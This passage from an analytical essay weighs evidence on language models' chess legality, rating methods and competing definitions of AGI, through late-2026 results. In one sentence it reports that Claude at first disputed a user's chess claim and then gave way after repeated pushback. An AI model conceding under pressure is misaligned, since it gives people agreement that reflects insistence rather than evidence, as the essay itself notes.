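or one illegal move in 5,000, about fifteen times fewer than it made. With only the six real illegal moves counted, it made one in about 3,800, which almost meets that standard.

The length of the task therefore matters as much as the error rate. Someone who wants a single suggestion from the model can accept 0.3%, but someone who wants it to finish games unattended probably can't. Acher saw even rare illegal moves as a warning for more critical uses and as a sign that the model had not fully learned the rules. The six real mistakes are only weak evidence that it hadn't, since people who know all the rules also overlook pinned pieces.

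### What an illegal move does to the score

A tester can leave a game with an illegal move out of the results or count it as a loss. Acher calculated scores both ways:

| Model and opponent | Games | Score if illegal games are left out | Score if they count as losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, Stockfish | 439 | 38% | 32% |
| GPT-4, Stockfish | 94 | 7% | 5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, random player | 61 | 99% | 73% |
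| GPT-4, random player | 85 | 99% | 69% |
| GPT-3.5 (chat), random player | 23 | 100% | 26% |

The choice makes little difference against Stockfish, because the models lost most of those games anyway. Against the random player, the chat version of GPT-3.5 can look perfect or hopeless depending on the choice. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct produced illegal outputs at a higher rate against the random player than against Stockfish, mostly because of unfinished promotions. A model that is winning easily promotes more pawns, so it has more chances to make that mistake.

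Acher estimated ratings with the method of FIDE, the international chess federation, which takes the average rating of the opponents and adds or subtracts an amount that depends on the score. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was rated 1743 with illegal games left out and 1696 with them counted as losses. He settled on about 1750, give or take 50, when the model always picked the most likely token. More randomness lowered its rating by over 200 points, much more than counting illegal games as losses did. GPT-4 was rated 1371 or 1305, but a player who loses nearly every game is hard to rate, and GPT-4 scored only four and a half points from 94 games.

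The rule also reversed one of Acher's findings. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct seemed stronger as Black (1809) than as White (1725) when illegal games were left out, but it was weaker as Black (1671 against 1715) when they were counted as losses. Leaving out the games it had "resigned" removed many of its defeats as Black, so counting those games as losses is a better way to measure its strength.

### Marcus and the random openings

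When people on X reported that the new model played at about 1800 Elo, Marcus replied that he found this "hard to swallow" because illegal moves were so commonly reported, and he asked about methods and sample size. The question was fair, because most claims on either side were based on a handful of games. Acher quoted it when he explained why he wanted to run hundreds of games.

Later that month Marcus shared an experiment which suggested that the model could not play properly if a game began with random moves. This would have been good evidence for his view that language models imitate familiar openings. But Acher and Paul Calcraft, another X user, discussed the experiment, ran more tests and could not reproduce the result. Calcraft posted a clarification and Marcus deleted his post. Acher praised this, and wished that academics would retract claims as openly.

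Acher then started 73 games with ten random moves before handing over to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and Stockfish. The model played legally to the end in 71 of them. Both failures were real illegal moves, which occurred in 2.7% of these games and 1.4% of ordinary ones. Two failures are too few to show whether random openings raised the rate, but the model could clearly still follow the rules in nearly every game. In the tests by Carlini and Karvonen, strange openings made language models play worse, so familiar openings seem to have helped with choosing good moves much more than with following the rules.

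Acher concluded that people had been right to be sceptical about illegal moves and to insist on replication. The random-openings episode shows why they should also insist on replicating reports of failure.

### Retries

Acher's first rule, under which one illegal output loses the game, is harsher than the one for people. In tournament chess, a player who makes an illegal move normally has to take it back while the opponent gets extra time, and only a second one loses. Under a rule like that, a model forfeits with probability

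1 − (1 − p)^n − np(1 − p)^(n − 1)

If 0.66% of GPT-4's moves are illegal and it makes 48 moves a game, it would forfeit about 4% of games under a rule that the second illegal move loses, compared with 27% if the first one loses. The true figure would probably be higher than 4%, because a model that has lost track of the position is likely to go wrong again.

A retry also has to give the model a chance to answer differently. A model that always picks the most likely token will usually give the same answer to the same prompt, so the tester has to tell it that the move was illegal or take its next most likely move, as Acher suggested.

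### Legality checkers

Some testers use a program that rejects the model's illegal moves or gives it a list of legal ones. *A Harness for LLM Chess*, a post on Lichess, describes a system that gives models a memory of the game and enforces the rules. The post attributes most of the models' terrible chess to bad prompting.

Whether to count the checker as part of the system depends on what the tester wants to measure. Chess websites refuse illegal moves, so people's online ratings already depend on a checker, and a model compared with those people should have one too. But the tester then can't cite the model's legal moves as evidence that it knows the rules, since even the random player in Acher's study never made an illegal move.

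Access to a list of legal moves doesn't make a weak model good at chess. In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) let models ask for a drawing of the board and a list of legal moves at every turn, and had each model play 30 games against an opponent that moved at random. Models without special training in reasoning won 0.7% of their games on average. They lost 72% of their games by failing to follow instructions, for instance by never choosing one of the three permitted actions. Reasoning models won 45% on average, and only one model, o3 at its medium setting, won every game.

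### People who can't see the board

Someone who has learned the rules and can see the board rarely makes an illegal move. But Acher's models received only a list of moves, so they were in effect playing blindfold. The LessWrong post *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* makes the same comparison for ChatGPT. Most casual players would struggle to finish a 50-move game blindfold.

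The comparison with blindfold chess slightly favors the models, because a blindfold player has to remember the moves, while a model can reread the whole record each time. The closest human equivalent is someone who reads the moves from a sheet of paper but has no board. That person's error rate would be the right baseline for Acher's 1.4%, but neither Acher nor the later testers measured it. The lack of a board is a weaker excuse when the prompt includes the position in FEN, as most later prompts do.

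### Chess in 2025

The most widely reported chess result of 2025 was a single match in which ChatGPT lost badly to a program written in 1979 for the Atari 2600 games console. Robert Caruso, an engineer, set up the match, which ChatGPT had predicted it would win. IBM's *An Atari game from 1979 “wrecked” ChatGPT in chess* explains that the old program searches a tree of possible moves and replies. The program also stores the position in memory, whereas ChatGPT had to keep track of it through a conversation, the format in which GPT-3.5 had done worst in 2023. The match shows that an ordinary user could still get hopeless chess from a leading chat model, but not how often this happens or how the model would have played with a full record of the game.

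That August, Acher reported in *GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking as Other LLMs in Chess* that a sequence of four moves was enough to make OpenAI's newest models play an illegal move. The same approach had worked on o3, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Acher had searched for a sequence that would cause a failure, and he called the result a very specific example. It shows that the weakness remained, but unlike his 2023 study, it gives no error rate.

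In the same month, Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, held an exhibition tournament for language models. Kaggle has since run far more games. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament between leading models of early 2026, with 40 games for each pair. The prompt gave the position in FEN and all the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. After an illegal or badly written move, the model was told only that the move was not legal. It lost the game if three more attempts also failed.

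The two best models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five, and often more than ten. Under Acher's rule those two would have forfeited nearly every game, and even the Gemini models might have forfeited up to one in five. The weaker models made most of their errors in the second half of the game, often by leaving their king in check. Marcus's description of models that get through the opening and then go wrong fits these weaker models much better than the strong ones.

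### The report on York University's website

In July 2026 a report titled *ChessBench: Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Adequate Internal Model of the Chessboard* appeared on a York University web server. Claude wrote it as a summary of results from the ChessBench website, and it is not a university study. In the post that published it, *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, jonathan (2026) explains that Claude at first disputed the poster's claim about chess and gave way after repeated pushback, so Claude's agreement adds no evidence beyond the benchmark figures.

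*ChessBench* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro as the strongest model, at 1149 Elo. It also reports a coherence score, which is the share of moves that are legal multiplied by the share of games with no illegal move. GPT-5.4 had the highest coherence, 0.915, so at most 8.5% of its games contained an illegal move. Claude wrongly attributed this figure to "the best model". Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.81, so up to 19% of its games may have contained an illegal move.

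Claude's main evidence that models lose track of the board was that Claude Opus went from 8% to 73% legal moves when the prompt listed the legal moves. But copying a move from a list requires no knowledge of the board, so the 27% of moves that were still illegal must have had some other cause. One likely cause is badly written answers. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), a test on single positions, 14.4% of Claude Opus's answers weren't valid chess notation, compared with 0.07% for GPT-5 at a moderate reasoning setting. The researchers counted all of these as illegal moves. Opus was also far from typical, since the top models on ChessBench made legal moves more than 90% of the time without a list.

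### One model, two ratings

In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (October 2026), Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071. ChessBench had rated the same Gemini model more than a thousand points lower. The two ratings are not directly comparable, because a gap that large on a single scale would mean that the higher-rated player could expect to score 99.8% against the lower-rated one.

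| Test | Highest-rated general model | Rating | What fixes the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debunking the Chessboard*, 2023 | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | about 1750 | Estimates for Stockfish's levels |
| *LLM Chess*, 2025 | o3, low reasoning | 758 | An engine's levels, matched to Chess.com |
| *Game Arena*, 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | The weakest model, set to 0 |
| *ChessBench*, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1149 | ChessBench's own scale |
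| Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | Chess networks with known Lichess ratings |

Elo ratings can be compared only within a group of players linked by games, so these numbers don't show that language models got much worse at chess between 2023 and 2025. Kaggle's 1325 for Gemini 3 Pro means that it is rated 1,325 points above DeepSeek V3.2, and can't be compared with the 1305 that Acher calculated for GPT-4. According to the notes to the *LLM Chess* leaderboard, even Chess.com and FIDE ratings are not comparable. Acher first thought that a rating of 1750 would put a player in the top 30% on Lichess, but changed this to the top 15% after a reader pointed out that Lichess ratings run higher than FIDE's.

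The treatment of illegal moves can also hold a rating down. A model that forfeits 19% of its games can't score more than 81%, however well it plays in the rest. By the Elo formula, that limits its rating to

400 × log₁₀(0.81 / 0.19) ≈ 250

points above the average of its opponents, if they are all of similar strength. Against strong opponents this hardly matters, but against weak ones it can hide most of what the model can do. It may account for part of Gemini's low rating on ChessBench.

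Bhaskar and colleagues also ran the general models at a high reasoning setting, where a game with GPT-5.6 Sol often cost more than $15. Acher had paid about 11 cents a game in 2023. They could afford only 32 games per model, so the margin of error for Gemini is roughly 175 points either way, which is far too small to explain the gap with ChessBench. On 1,000 positions from ordinary human games, Gemini's chosen move avoided a serious mistake 89% of the time. Epoch AI (2025) used a stricter standard, asking models to find the best move in chess puzzles, and no leading model got 40% right.

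The same researchers built a much stronger player by connecting a small language model to a neural network trained only on chess. Its rating reached 2697, close to that of the median grandmaster on Lichess. Without the chess network, an early version's rating fell from 1782 to 514, the rating they gave to a model that lost every game. Nobody would credit the language model alone with grandmaster chess, and using a legality checker also makes it unclear, to a lesser degree, how much credit the model deserves.

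The evidence for progress since 2023 is strongest for playing strength. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 2201 is on a Lichess scale and 1750 is closer to a FIDE one, so part of the difference comes from the scales, but general chat models are clearly much stronger than GPT-4, which scored 4.5 points in 94 games. Progress in following the rules is harder to establish. GPT-5.4 broke them in at most 8.5% of its games and GPT-4 in about 30%, but under different prompts, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's rate was already 1.4% if its resignations and typing errors are excluded. A proper comparison would test old and new models with the same prompts, opponents and retry rule. OpenAI is shutting down the older models, and both OpenAI and Google have released newer ones than any in these tests.

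## From particular failures to a verdict on general intelligence

In 2023 Marcus drew two conclusions from the same failures: that GPT-4 was not an AGI, and that AGI was a long way off. With X standing for a task such as following the rules of chess, the argument for the more modest conclusion is:

- An AGI can reliably do what ordinary adults can do.
- Ordinary adults can do X.
- This model can't reliably do X.
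- Therefore this model is not an AGI.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the definition in the opening line and the result of the test must accept the conclusion. An optimist can still dispute the test, for instance by arguing that the prompt was poor, or propose another definition, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig did in *Noema*.

To conclude that the model is far from AGI, Marcus needs the further premise that it fails at a game or puzzle because it lacks some ingredient that more progress of the same kind will not supply. The failure alone can't establish this, because a minor fault can produce the same failure as a missing ingredient, just as a car won't start whether its battery is flat or its engine is missing.

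### Difference in kind and distance in years

If a model does lack an ingredient of general intelligence, it differs in kind from an AGI. The number of years until AGI is a separate question, because it depends on how long the ingredient takes to invent.

GPT-4 couldn't reliably multiply five-digit numbers, but reasoning models soon could. If reinforcement learning on chains of thought was a missing ingredient, Marcus was right that GPT-4 lacked one, but researchers added it in under two years. If it was more progress of the same kind, fixing the failure required nothing new. Either way, the failure was no sign that AGI was far off.

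AGI might also need no new ideas and still take decades, if each improvement cost ten times as much as the last.

The example also shows why someone who uses the missing-ingredient premise should say beforehand what counts as progress of the same kind. An optimist can call reasoning models more of the same because they are still neural networks that predict tokens, while a sceptic can call them something else because their training method is new. Without a definition set in advance, both can claim any later success as support for their view.

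### Marcus's definition and his five tests

Marcus gave his own definition of AGI in 2022, after Elon Musk predicted that it would arrive by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, defined it as a flexible, general intelligence that is about as resourceful and reliable as a human being, or more so. He then offered Musk a bet on five things that he thought AI would not be able to do in 2029:

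- watch a film and explain its characters, their conflicts and their motives
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's description
- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Musk would win if AI managed at least three. In 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to do them all, since three separate programs would not be general. He had originally offered $100,000, and within a week others had raised the stake to $500,000. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) repeated the challenge in a *Fortune* article, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Musk accepted neither this bet nor a later one, described in Marcus's *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, on whether AI would surpass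 human intelligence by the end of 2025.

The five tests don't match the definition closely. Most adults can follow a film and a novel, but very few can write 10,000 lines of faultless code or formalise a proof. An ordinary adult would therefore pass three tests at most, and one who can't cook would fall short of the threshold for AGI. A system could also reach the threshold by passing the film, novel and code tests while failing at many things that every adult does. These compromises are reasonable in a bet, which needs a clear outcome more than a perfect definition, but they make the result only a rough guide to whether AGI has arrived.

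GPT-4 met none of the five conditions. It couldn't even take in a whole novel at once, because its largest version accepted about 32,000 tokens and an 80,000-word novel is roughly 100,000 tokens. Models in late 2026 have come furthest on the mathematical test. The cooking test also requires a robot, which a better language model would not provide.

### A ladder of levels

In *Levels of AGI* (November 2023), Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, proposed several levels of AGI instead of one threshold. They assessed how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it covers. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "Competent" one does at least as well as the median adult who has the relevant skill. The three higher levels require a system to reach the 90th percentile of those adults, reach the 99th, and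 outperform everyone. To count as general at a given level, a system has to reach that level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT as Emerging AGI and thought nobody had built a Competent AGI. This scheme removes much of the dispute about GPT-4, because an optimist could say it was already an AGI of the lowest grade while Marcus could say it was well below a typical skilled adult at most things.

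The models of late 2026 are harder to assign to a level. They are far above the median skilled adult in mathematics and programming, but a model's level depends on how well it performs most cognitive tasks, and nobody has tested a representative sample of the ones skilled adults do.

### A scorecard with Marcus's name on it

A scorecard marks a model on many abilities separately, which shows where it is weak. The most detailed one comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which has Marcus among its 33 authors. By the paper's definition, an AGI has to be at least as versatile and as capable in its thinking as an adult with a good education. It takes its ten areas of ability from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by analysing over a century of results from human mental tests. The areas count equally, and a system needs full marks in all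 of them to be an AGI.

| Area, out of 10 points | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total, out of 100 | 27 | 57 |

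Many of the puzzles of 2023 tested on-the-spot reasoning, which covers deduction, planning, theory of mind and working out a rule from examples. GPT-4 scored 0 for it and GPT-5 scored 7, so those failures did not show a lasting gap. Both models scored 0 for storing long-term memories, the ability to keep learning from experience. This is a much better candidate for what the models lack, but chess, counting and multiplication hardly tested it.

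The total score is less informative than the individual scores. A system with full marks on everything except memory storage would score 90%, which sounds close to AGI. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new long-term memories. He still scored above average on intelligence tests, but he needed care for the rest of his life. People could reasonably disagree about whether such a system would be an AGI.

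We also can't use the total to predict how many years remain. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take about 42 months and AGI would arrive in early 2029. But ten of those points are for storing memories, where GPT-5 made no progress over GPT-4, and at that rate AGI would never arrive.

Hendrycks and colleagues scored only these two models. GPT-6.2's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that late-2026 models would do better at on-the-spot reasoning. Memory is harder to judge, because GPT-6 Astra kept track of the games' rules in written notes and saved reasoning. A tester would have to decide whether such notes count as storing memories or as a workaround for being unable to store them.

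Reliability, which was central to Marcus's 2022 definition, is not one of the ten areas. Avoiding made-up facts counts for only part of the memory retrieval score. The scorecard also leaves out physical abilities, so a system could score 100% and still fail the kitchen test.

### Can intelligence have a single scale?

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject ranking minds on one scale. They describe general intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no natural way to weight them. If they are combined into one score, a different but equally plausible set of weights could give a very different result.

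Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", better than any person at some tasks while making mistakes at others that few people would make. Every mind has blind spots. Humans could seem hopeless at echolocation by a dolphin's standards, and apes can't spell but presumably have some general intelligence. They conclude that errors on apparently easy tasks don't, on their own, show that a system lacks even outstanding general intelligence. A high score on an IQ test doesn't show that it has broad abilities, either.

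This is a good objection to the definition that opens Marcus's argument, at least if failing one ordinary task is enough to disqualify a model. But it can't excuse an unlimited number of failures. A system that fails at many unrelated tasks has a narrower range of abilities, however strange its mind is, and we can test for this by counting failures across a broad set of tasks.

If intelligence has no single scale, "far from AGI" has no clear meaning as a distance between two minds. It can still mean that a system is many years from passing a named test. Unlike most of what either side wrote in 2023, Marcus's offer to Musk named such tests.

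### The essay in *Nature*

In February 2026 four researchers at the University of California San Diego renewed the claim that AGI had arrived. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answered yes. Johnson, who described the essay for the university, explains that they considered three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence:

- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a study from March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time.
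- Expert level: gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They held that leading models had reached the expert level. They didn't think general intelligence required the superhuman level, because hardly anyone reaches it.

Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on a philosophy website, quotes several of the essay's arguments. Chen and colleagues wrote that we infer other people's understanding from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and that the evidence accumulates even though no single test is decisive. They replied to the standard objection that models make things up by noting that people have false memories. To the objection that models need far more examples than children do, they replied that a chess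 master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a single year. On their account, a system has a world model if it can work out how things would go under changed conditions. Marcus demands much more, a stable record that the system updates, so the two sides could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model has a world model.

Their answer about made-up facts is incomplete. As one reader on Daily Nous pointed out, a philosophy professor can tell you roughly where their own answers are shaky, and you could check whether they do make more mistakes there. Someone who knows which of their memories are doubtful is much easier to rely on than someone who makes the same number of mistakes without knowing this.

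### What explains the behaviour?

The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a more basic objection in the same discussion. In principle, a large enough look-up table, with a stored answer for every possible question, could pass any typed test, and nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin concluded that we can't define intelligence by behaviour. We infer it as the best explanation of behaviour, and a good inference takes account of everything we know. We know that a person who gives clever answers has a human brain, while a computer that gives them was built by engineers and trained on human writing. Maudlin compared this to judging fruit in a shop, where a glance is normally enough, but not if you know that people have been making convincing imitations.

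Maudlin is right that a tester should use this information. It can't by itself decide the matter, however, because the rival explanations also have to fit the results. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could receive

50,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

different prompts of 20 tokens. Even if only one in a trillion makes sense, that leaves more prompts than there are atoms in the observable universe, usually put at about 10⁸⁰. No real model can be a complete look-up table. Maudlin granted that such a table would be impossibly large and said that his point was conceptual. But the question about GPT-4 and its successors is empirical, and the serious alternatives to intelligence are partial recall and narrow methods that work only on familiar tasks. Altered tasks can distinguish these from a more general ability. GPT-4 often did badly on such tasks, and the best models of 2026 do much better.

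Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed that Chen and colleagues began by defining AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, then dismissed the requirement that AGI have a body as biased towards humans. But a definition in terms of human tasks is already centred on humans. Chen and colleagues could avoid the problem by explicitly excluding physical skills, as Hendrycks and colleagues did.

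### The reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus

Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied that Chen's group had weakened the original meaning of AGI, which was flexible and robust competence in new situations. They also argued, from psychology, against trusting good performance, because similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland reported that they had trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and that the pigeons could then sort pictures they had never seen. Nobody concludes from this that pigeons can reason flexibly about people.

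They also cited an experiment in which language models and people judged the reliability of news sources. The models often gave the same ratings as people, but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, whereas the models usually gave a confident answer, even when the prompt mentioned the uncertainty.

This is good evidence of a difference between the models and people, but the researchers found it by looking at behaviour. The models' confidence was visible in their answers, so a test that scored confidence as well as the final rating would have caught the difference. Similarly, giving the pigeons a different task could show the limits of their ability. Both examples support broader tests, but they don't show that a system could pass every reasonable test and still lack general intelligence.

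Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cited an economist's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and evidence that only a minority of firms see meaningful returns. We might expect a larger effect if companies could hire a generally intelligent machine cheaply. But the estimate is a forecast, and companies can take years to reorganise their work around a new technology. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had themselves objected to definitions that replace cognitive standards with economic ones.

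They also cited models' limited independence, writing that models lack lasting goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning and depend on people to set up tasks and correct mistakes. By then, language models had solved some of the open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős collected. They thought this changed little, because the models had mostly recombined known techniques and some of the problems had stayed open only because few people had worked on them.

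### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, in 1859. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The next day the Lean community certified that the code compiled, that it proved the right statement and that it didn't exploit a bug in the checker.

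In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, published two days after the release, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it showed AGI had arrived. He argued that if AGI had arrived, Claude would not have needed an exceptional mathematician to guide it for months.

That argument sets the bar too high. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis alone in 167 years, and needing collaborators doesn't mean mathematicians lack general intelligence. How much Alpöge guided Claude does matter to how much of the achievement was Claude's. But models don't always need such guidance in mathematics. Torres notes that OpenAI had released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt.

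Marcus also compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997, an impressive use of brute force that didn't carry over to much else. The comparison works better for the method than for the systems, since Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes programs and essays. Claude relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. A computer can check whether an answer in mathematics is right, which isn't possible for most questions in business or biology. Marcus had predicted in 2024 that methods based on checking would help mathematics more than other fields.

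He also complained that the proof was 250,000 pages long and had so far yielded no new techniques. That may change as mathematicians study it. Michael Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), reports successful checks of a version with only 76,000 lines of code, posted on 25 November.

In 2025 Marcus had treated success with code as vindicating his case for hybrids. He made no such claim about the Riemann proof, although he called Lean symbolic AI and stressed how much the work depended on it. By his broad definition, Claude with Lean is a hybrid. He could fairly say that a neural network alone would have been much less trustworthy, since nobody could have checked 17 million lines by eye. But Lean has existed since 2013, so if a symbolic checker was all that neural networks lacked, one was already available when Marcus and Davis wrote that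 AGI was probably several paradigm shifts away.

### Long tasks and professional work

In November 2026 the evaluation group METR reported on the length of tasks AI can complete, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. For the best public models it is now up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software, and it doubles about every 3.6 months.

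Half the time is far from reliable. If a model is equally likely to go wrong at every point in a task, its chance of completing a task of t hours is

0.5^(t/27)

On that assumption, the model would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about four hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 23 minutes. If the horizon kept doubling at the same rate, models would complete tasks that take a full working day 99% of the time in about 16 months. The assumption is crude and the trend may not last, but the calculation shows that a model can be unreliable today without lacking some special ingredient. The same steady progress could let models complete longer tasks and make them more reliable.

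That month, the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own staff's work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models tended to stick with their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work.

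Epoch's result supports the complaint that benchmarks miss much of what matters at work. It doesn't show that the models fall below ordinary adults, because Epoch employs specialists and most adults couldn't do their jobs either. The weaknesses it found are more interesting than illegal chess moves as possible signs that the models lack something general intelligence requires. Someone who can't tell when another person's work is better will find it hard to improve their own. But this is a single measurement, so it can't show whether the weakness is shrinking.

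METR's main figures come from tasks with checkable answers, while Epoch's staff graded the work by hand. These results and the Riemann proof fit Marcus's view that AI advances fastest where a computer can check the result. This suggests a more specific version of the missing-ingredient premise, in which developers know how to train models on problems with checkable answers but not on other problems. But METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

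### The bet with Miles Brundage

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did accept one of Marcus's bets. On 30 December 2024 the two agreed on ten tasks. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms. If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to one Marcus chooses. At those stakes, the bet favours Brundage only if the chance of at least eight successes is above 10/11, or about 91%.

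They expected ordinary adults to manage four of the tasks: following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything, and learning almost any new video game. Two more, writing legal briefs without imaginary cases and producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, need professional skill. The last four are at the limit of human ability: writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar, making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and converting arbitrary proofs into a form that a computer can check.

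Marcus and Brundage agreed that doing eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality, which seems right. A system that did all six of the easier tasks would still need to do two of the hardest. Probably no living person could do eight, so doing fewer would not show that a system was less general than a person. Marcus could win the bet even if AI could do everything that ordinary adults can do at a desk.

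The bet is still open. GPT-6.2's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that the video-game task may be within reach, though those games are small. The Riemann proof had too much human involvement to meet the condition for scientific discoveries, which allows little or none. It also doesn't quite match the mathematical task, which requires a system to convert other people's proofs from 20 papers in different areas and get all 20 right. A system that converted each paper correctly 96.6% of the time would have only an even chance of doing so.

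In an undated snapshot of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. They also gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve at least three of the five things in his offer to Musk before 2030. The two forecasts are compatible because the offer to Musk sets a lower bar and allows two more years.

Marcus repeated his doubts at a technology conference in Dubai in December 2026. According to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı (*NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*), he said AGI would not arrive in 2027 because current systems lack reliability and deep understanding. In 2022 he had thought AGI was probably decades away. A forecast about 2027 alone is a much weaker claim, and even Legg, who gives minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028, might accept it.
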